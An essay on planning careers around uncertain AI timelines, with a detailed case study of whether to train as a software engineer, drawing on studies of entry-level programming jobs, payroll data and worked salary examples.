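A group can prepare for several futures at once more easily than a person can, because its members can divide the work. In the town below Ord's volcano, some people can plan an evacuation in case it erupts within a year, while others build earthworks to divert the lava in case it takes ten. One person who tries to do both jobs may do neither well. Similarly, someone who splits each week evenly between a PhD and urgent policy work may finish the PhD too late and miss the important meetings.

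For people who want to affect how AI turns out, the best planning horizon therefore depends on their position as well as their forecast. Delaney thinks staff at leading AI companies and key government officials should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree about the probabilities. Taylor and MacAskill add that funders should lean towards 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. They tentatively recommend 2045 for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as preventing a coup carried out with AI.

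The best plan also depends on what other people are working on. The first few people who prepare for an early arrival can do the most urgent work, and later ones add less. Ord thinks governments give early arrival far too little attention, while people who already work on AI risks may give it too much. If both are true, a civil servant can add more by preparing for 2028, and a new AI safety researcher can add more by starting a project that takes five years. But nobody has a reliable count of how much work is aimed at each date.

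Some people disagree with him about that balance, arguing that work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, while slow projects achieve little if it comes early. Forethought partly agrees, because research aimed at short timelines also trains people who can later work on other problems. But some slow work has to start early. For example, a researcher who wants China to have a strong AI safety field by 2035 probably has to begin well before then.

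### Securing an income

Most people also need their career to pay the bills, and the deadline for earning money is different from the deadline for having an impact. Research on AI safety might stop mattering soon after AI can do it, while an ordinary job could keep paying for years after general AI arrives. People also can't average money across scenarios as they can average impact, because a high salary in one future doesn't make up for losing a home in another.

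Suppose someone has a secure job that pays $50,000, and retraining would give them an 80% chance of a job that pays $80,000 and a 20% chance of no job for two years. Retraining has a higher average income, $64,000, and is a reasonable gamble for someone with two years of living costs in the bank. For someone with no savings, the bad outcome could mean eviction or debts that take a decade to repay. Savings are therefore useful in every scenario, and someone without them may have to turn down risks that would pay off on average.

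Savings take time to build. Saving a fifth of take-home pay adds three months of living costs each year, before interest. Someone who starts now will have saved six months of living costs if their job lasts two more years, and eighteen months if it lasts six. Saving a third of take-home pay doubles both figures.

Todd isn't sure it makes sense to look for a job that will resist automation in 40 years. He argues that by then AI will either have caused a catastrophe or made society 100 or 1,000 times richer, in which case most people's needs will be met. He may be right about the distant future, but his argument assumes that ordinary people receive some of the new wealth, and it leaves out the years in between. Todd himself thinks unemployment of around 10% could be quite likely, because AI may change jobs faster than people can move to new ones.

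He names four things that make a skill more likely to gain value:

- AI has trouble doing the last part of the work.
- The skill makes AI more useful, so demand for it grows as AI improves.
- People would buy much more of the result if it were cheaper. This is probably truer of healthcare than of accountancy, since most people need their accounts done only once a year.
- Other workers can't learn it quickly. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant may be hard to automate but is fairly easy to take up, whereas electricians who work on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises.

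On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Todd's discussion of skills offered two main options, getting close to AI or getting far from it. A skill that is gaining value can still pay less than one that is losing value. He would not tell a student who could become a consultant to become a plumber instead, because consultants earn so much more today. For example, if consulting pays $100,000 and falls by 10% a year, and plumbing pays $60,000 and rises by 5% a year, the plumber has the higher salary from the fifth year. The plumber's total earnings don't catch up until the eighth year, even without counting an apprenticeship. If consulting work vanished after two years, the consultant would have earned $67,000 more by then, but would have to retrain alongside many other former office workers. Todd thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who can't decide between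 college and a trade.

Experience may protect workers for longer than qualifications do. Ord suggests in the interview with Wiblin that even a superintelligent AI might begin like a brilliant graduate, without the relationships, trust and practical knowledge that senior jobs require. He thinks it could take six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. If so, people who care mostly about income have a reason to enter a field soon and gain experience, even where more training would be the better choice for doing good. This advantage could be brief if many copies of an AI can pool what they learn.

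Investments can help if wages fall across all jobs, a risk that no choice of career removes. Todd describes an economic model by Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold as AI spreads, then crash some years after it can do every task. If 1% of tasks always need a person, wages in the same model keep rising indefinitely. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but if wages did crash, more of the economy's income would go to the owners of chips, robots and companies, so a worker who also owned a broad range of shares would have some protection. Shares in AI companies could help a translator whose work disappears because AI does well, but an employee of an AI company who buys them could lose both job and savings if the industry crashes.

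### The costs of being wrong

In the worked example, someone who starts now and turns out to have 20 years achieves 45 units less than they could have, while someone who trains first and turns out to have two years loses only 4. People often worry more about the second mistake because three wasted years are easier to imagine than a better career that never happened. Ord thinks that this fear leads people to choose the plan they would regret least instead of the one with the most impact, and that feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

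The personal consequences of a wrong guess can be more lopsided. Someone sure that AI will arrive by 2028 might leave a degree unfinished, stop paying into a pension or put off having children, and find in 2035 that not all of this can be undone. A commenter on *how much to optimize for the short timelines scenario* asks people who plan for early AI to consider what they have given up that they "will be sad about if the world doesn't end". Expecting AI too late can be just as serious a mistake for someone who borrows heavily for a long professional course and graduates after employers have stopped hiring beginners.

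Making large commitments late or in stages reduces both risks. A course that awards a qualification after one year is safer than one that awards nothing until the fourth, and employer-funded training is safer than training funded by a loan. A student who takes a year's leave to try AI policy work can return to the degree if AI progress is slow or the work doesn't suit them, while one who withdraws may have to apply again.

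## Should someone still train as a software engineer?

In 2023, a former copywriter in mid-career asked a forum whether to enter software engineering. AI writing tools were already reducing the need for writers, and the copywriter didn't want to spend 6 to 12 months training for another job that AI would soon take over. The engineers the copywriter had consulted all said AI was no threat to their jobs, though they often added that it might be in 20 or 30 years.

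One engineer on the forum argued more carefully that software is a good bet, because either AI can't replace software engineers for a while, or it will automate every other career soon after replacing them. The engineer also predicted that if AI and a non-technical person who knows the business could together replace a programmer, something like a singularity (change too fast for anyone to foresee) would follow within five years.

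The copywriter at first planned to train as a software engineer and took introductory courses in several programming languages. During those months, technology companies laid off more people, coding tools improved, and graduates of bootcamps (short, intensive programming courses) had more trouble finding work. The copywriter concluded that a beginner might soon be worth little more to an employer than the AI, and gave up the plan.

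The engineer's argument depends on four premises, the last of them unstated:

1. If AI automates software engineering late, a new engineer will have a long career first.
2. If AI automates it early, every other career will follow soon afterwards.
3. If all careers end at about the same time, nobody loses by having chosen software.
4. Until AI can do the whole job, employers will keep hiring engineers, including beginners.

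### Early or late, short gap or long

The argument leaves out the possibility that AI automates software early and most other work much later. The engineer knew this was the weak point and asked to hear from anyone who could imagine AI doing nearly all software engineering without taking every other job in the same decade. Several forecasters can imagine this. In August, Brendan Halstead estimated up to a one in four chance that general AI arrives more than ten years after automated coding, and slow adoption could keep people in other jobs even longer.

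Suppose a programmer and an accountant are both 45 and plan to retire at 65. AI automates coding in either 3 or 15 years, and accountancy either 2 or 20 years after that. To keep the example simple, each job ends as soon as AI can do it.

| | Short gap (2 years) | Long gap (20 years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Early automation of coding (3 years)** | The programmer works 3 more years and the accountant 5 | The programmer works 3 more years and the accountant 20 |
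| **Late automation of coding (15 years)** | The programmer works 15 more years and the accountant 17 | The programmer works 15 more years and the accountant 20 |

The programmer does worst if coding is automated early and the gap is long, working 17 fewer years than the accountant. With a short gap the difference is only two years, and governments would probably do more to help if most office workers were losing their jobs than if only programmers were. A 25-year-old programmer would work 20 fewer years than the accountant in both long-gap cases, but if coding jobs last 15 years, they would at least have had time to save and gain experience.

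The long gap also gives the programmer time for a second career. Someone who loses a job in three years and retrains for two could still work for 15 years in another field, though they would start at the bottom and compete with other former programmers. With a short gap, AI would automate the new field just as they finished retraining. So the long gap is the worst case relative to other people's careers, and how bad it is depends on whether the programmer can afford to retrain.

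It is probably also less likely than the table suggests, because many forecasters expect the gap to be short if automation starts early. But early automation looks much more likely than it did in 2023, so the engineer's argument now depends more on the gap being short.

The premise that nobody loses when all careers end together holds fairly well for office jobs. It holds less well for manual jobs, which will probably last until companies have built enough robots. It also leaves out the cost of training, since someone who has just paid for a course when all careers end is worse off than someone who kept working.

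### Could engineers' jobs outlast the writing of code?

Mechanize, a company founded to automate all work, has given the best argument that software engineering will last. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, May 2025) predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most engineers' jobs. Compilers, which turn programmers' code into machine instructions, have written nearly all machine code for decades. In 2000, a web page that kept loading as the reader scrolled required a great deal of handwritten code. By 2025 it required only a few lines, and there were more software engineers than before.

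Erdil and his colleagues expected engineers to spend more of their time deciding what an application should do, planning features, testing, and coordinating with other teams. An AI that could do all of this could do almost any job at a computer, so they think software engineering may be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" office jobs to be automated.

If they are right, early automation with a long gap can hardly happen to the profession as a whole, because most other office jobs would disappear before the last engineering jobs did. That supports the forum engineer's conclusion. But it could still happen to people who mostly write code from instructions, as most beginners do at first.

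The comparison with compilers is weak because a compiler needs exact instructions, which somebody who can program has to write, whereas an AI can start from a vague request. In research on coding sessions with its model Claude, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation accomplished what they set out to do nearly as often as software engineers did. Typically the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

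This comes close to meeting the condition in the forum engineer's prediction, that a non-technical person with an AI can do a programmer's work. But people in other occupations probably attempt easier tasks, and finishing a session doesn't show that they could keep a bank's payment system running for years. The condition is met for small pieces of software at most, so it is too early to start counting the five years.

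The number of engineering jobs also depends on demand for software. TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, argues that better tools make software cheaper and allow new kinds of products, so people buy more of it. If AI lets each engineer produce three times as much, employers need more engineers only if customers want more than three times as much software. Demand has grown enough in the past and could do so again, but employers might still fill the new jobs with experienced engineers rather than beginners.

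### What has happened to software jobs

The number of programmers in the United States is still growing, but more slowly than before. Crane and Soto (2026), the Federal Reserve economists whose estimate Narayanan and Kapoor cite, studied occupations that involve a lot of programming in *AI and Coder Employment*. These occupations make up about 3.7% of US workers, according to The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds*. Crane and Soto found that a slowdown in the industries that employ programmers didn't explain the change. Something seems to have affected programming itself from around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

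Job advertisements have recovered recently. *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites data from the job site Indeed in which postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than those for other occupations. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying* (2026) reports that senior and AI-related roles led the recovery.

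Beginners have done much worse. The Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and Girls Who Code, a charity that promotes computer science education, studied tens of millions of job postings (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*).

| US software developer postings | Early 2022 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share asking for two years' experience or less | 19.3% | 14.1% |
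| Share asking for ten years or more | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Median advertised pay, entry level | About $95,000 | About $114,000 |
| Median advertised pay, senior | $137,000 | $173,000 |

Entry-level postings have fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT came out. Beginners who get hired are still well paid, although advertised pay has slipped from a peak of about $118,000 in late 2025.

*As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that unemployment among recent computer science and computer engineering graduates is about 7.1%, according to an Associated Press analysis. Recent graduates in philosophy and art history are more likely to have a job, partly because so many students chose computing during the boom. Most computing graduates still find work, but increasingly at small businesses that want help using AI.

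### The Stanford payroll study and its critics

The best-known evidence that AI is hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper by three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated since. They used records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with or do, then compared employment in each group by age.

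Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. The shortfall came from employers hiring fewer young people, since young workers in exposed jobs had become less likely to leave or be dismissed.

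The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service. For developers aged 22 to 25, *A proposal* (Seldo, 2026) cites a drop in employment of nearly 20% from the peak in late 2022. That is an actual fall, whereas the 19% measures how far young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind others their age.

Google's economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet think rising interest rates explain most of the early decline. Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, make three main points:

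- *Timing.* Advertisements for the most exposed jobs peaked in March and April 2022, when the Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT. For software engineers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline measured in the first version of the Stanford study had happened by June 2023, before most firms could have reorganised around AI.
- *Narrow age groups.* Imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If it hires nobody for a year and dismisses nobody, the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter because its oldest members turn 26 and no one replaces its youngest. A general hiring freeze can therefore look like an attack on the young.
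- *Seniority.* Advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel.

The timing argument is strong for 2022 and 2023. SIEPR notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls, the decline for young workers wasn't notable until 2024, when AI was far more capable. But interest rates explain the later period poorly. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), the Stanford economists argue that rates affect overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more, and the shortfall has kept widening long after rates peaked.

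Narrow age groups do affect the results, but a general hiring freeze would also have shrunk the youngest group in less exposed jobs, and that group grew. Young people in exposed jobs that don't require a degree fell behind too, although many of them start work before 22. On seniority, the Burning Glass figures show that junior and senior developer postings diverged. Iscenko and Curto Millet looked at all the most exposed occupations, and their data ended in August 2025, so their finding and the Burning Glass finding could both be correct.

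Education is a more serious problem for the Stanford study. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree, the figure halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically significant. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons other than AI. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The economists don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

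Young people without degrees are struggling too. According to *Smells Like Teen Unemployment*, from the think tank Economic Innovation Group, unemployment among 15- to 18-year-olds has risen 4 percentage points from its post-pandemic low, compared with 1.5 points for recent graduates. Few teenagers do work that AI can do, so something else must also be making it harder for young people to find jobs.

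The cause of the decline in entry-level jobs matters much more to someone who would finish training in 2029 than to someone applying this year, when openings are scarce either way. If interest rates and overhiring caused most of the decline, these jobs should recover. If AI did, they will probably become scarcer as it improves. The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that both contributed and that AI's share has grown since 2024.

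### Why partial automation hurts beginners most

Another forum reply in 2023 suggested that this might be an especially good time to start, because AI would put newcomers nearly level with experienced programmers. Early experiments seemed to support this. In one that SIEPR describes, programmers finished a task 56% faster with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and the less experienced gained most. Yet employers have come to favour experienced people. Senior engineers can now give AI the simple tasks that it helps beginners do.

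Anthropic is an extreme example. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that juniors made up a smaller share of the company's technical hires than before, and that its hiring managers increasingly valued autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) quotes the figures, which show that since early 2025 juniors have fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. According to a summary in Chinese, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (华尔街见闻), about a fifth of software engineering managers said in April that they had hired fewer people because of AI.

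In The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work. The company therefore looks for people with good intuition about what to try.

However, the company tripled in size over the past year. If its technical staff also tripled, a fall in the share of juniors from 21% to 14% would mean it now employs twice as many of them as before. The company also sells the product that its report describes as transforming work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays researchers' doubts about the company's motives and framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing.

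So the assumption that employers will keep hiring until AI can do the whole job has held for experienced engineers but largely failed for beginners. In a similar online discussion in 2023, a programmer with almost 40 years' experience predicted that AI would do a junior developer's work in two to three years and a senior's in six to ten. The prediction about junior developers was close. The forum engineer was right that AI wouldn't soon replace software engineers, but that applied less to the copywriter, who was trying to become a junior engineer.

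More hopefully, The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026) reports that 48% of UK firms plan to hire more software staff. The figure comes from a charity that trains programmers, though, and the planned hires may not include beginners. Seldo, a blogger on software development, blames part of the collapse in junior hiring on interviews. He says employers used to test juniors by asking them to write code and haven't yet found a good test for the job as it is now. He proposes giving candidates one AI that plays a customer and another to build with, then seeing who works out what the customer needs. If employers learn to recognise that skill, some entry-level jobs could return even as AI improves.

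### The student

A student starting a four-year degree now would graduate around 2030, when AI may well be able to do all coding. If it can, and the gap is long, a degree that taught mostly programming would be a poor investment. If automation comes late, the same degree could lead to decades of well-paid work. Experienced engineers might even be scarce, because firms are training so few now.

Computer science still makes sense for a student who likes it and is good at it, preferably combined with a field that has its own employers, such as biology, energy or finance. If coding is automated early and general AI takes much longer, the student could still work in the other field. Shrinidhi Rao of the Burning Glass Institute argues in Lichtenberg's article that AI makes rigorous quantitative education more necessary. The organization that partnered on her study exists to promote that education,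 but the job postings do show employers asking for more skill.

Experience before graduation matters more than it used to. The Stanford economists' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that young people have lost ground in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks, while experienced people have gained in those that rely on practice. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a student who got almost no response to hundreds of applications. He was hired after he told someone at an engineering conference about his group project, an AI search tool. That person worked for a civil engineering firm that knew it needed help with AI. A student who reaches the third year without an internship or a project that somebody uses should take that as a warning and consider leaning towards the second field.

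### The career changer

For someone in the copywriter's position, the chance of getting a first job matters more than when general AI arrives. Suppose a course takes a year and costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay. The new job would pay $114,000, the median salary in advertisements for entry-level jobs, and the old job pays $64,000 less. Someone who doesn't get hired would go back to their old job at the same pay.

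| How long the new job lasts | Chance of being hired needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 94% |
| 2 years | 47% |
| 3 years | 31% |
| 5 years | 19% |

If the job lasts three years, the course is worth taking on average for anyone with more than about a one in three chance of being hired. Someone without savings should want much better odds than that. A bootcamp's hiring figures for recent graduates, including those who found no job, are the best guide to the chance of being hired.

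A general programming course is now a bad bet for most people in this position. It prepares them for the part of the profession that is shrinking fastest, where they would compete with younger applicants who have degrees. The copywriter's decision looks right on the evidence available then and since, although anyone hired in early 2024 would now have almost three years' experience and be past the hardest stage.

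For someone considering a career change, building software for the field they already know is usually more promising than retraining as an engineer. Anthropic found that people with more knowledge of the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction and succeeded more often, though experts did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. A former copywriter who understands marketing could learn enough to build tools for agencies in a few weeks instead of a year, and would still have their marketing experience if the software work ran out. Someone who enjoys this work and finds paying customers has much better evidence for a full career change than a course can give.

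### The senior engineer

Experienced engineers are doing well. Their advertised pay has risen 26% in four years, employers are competing for their judgment, and few of them have a reason to leave now. But they could mistake this demand for security. AI has already taken over much of the work that juniors did, and if it acquires good judgment while other professions adopt it slowly, it will automate senior engineers' work long before it automates work in those professions.

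A senior engineer can prepare while the pay is good. Saving a large part of a $173,000 salary gives them time to retrain, which the programmer in the worst case needs most. Moving towards work that involves customers, regulators or physical equipment helps more than learning another programming language. Erdil and his colleagues suggest engineering management, product management or running a company. These jobs should outlast coding, but there are far fewer of them than there are engineers, and general AI would eventually take them over too.

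If advertised pay and openings for software engineers with ten years' experience fall while jobs in other professions hold steady, and interest rates don't explain the drop, AI has probably begun to replace senior engineers as well. An engineer who watches for this, and already has savings and contacts in another industry, can move before most of their colleagues start looking.
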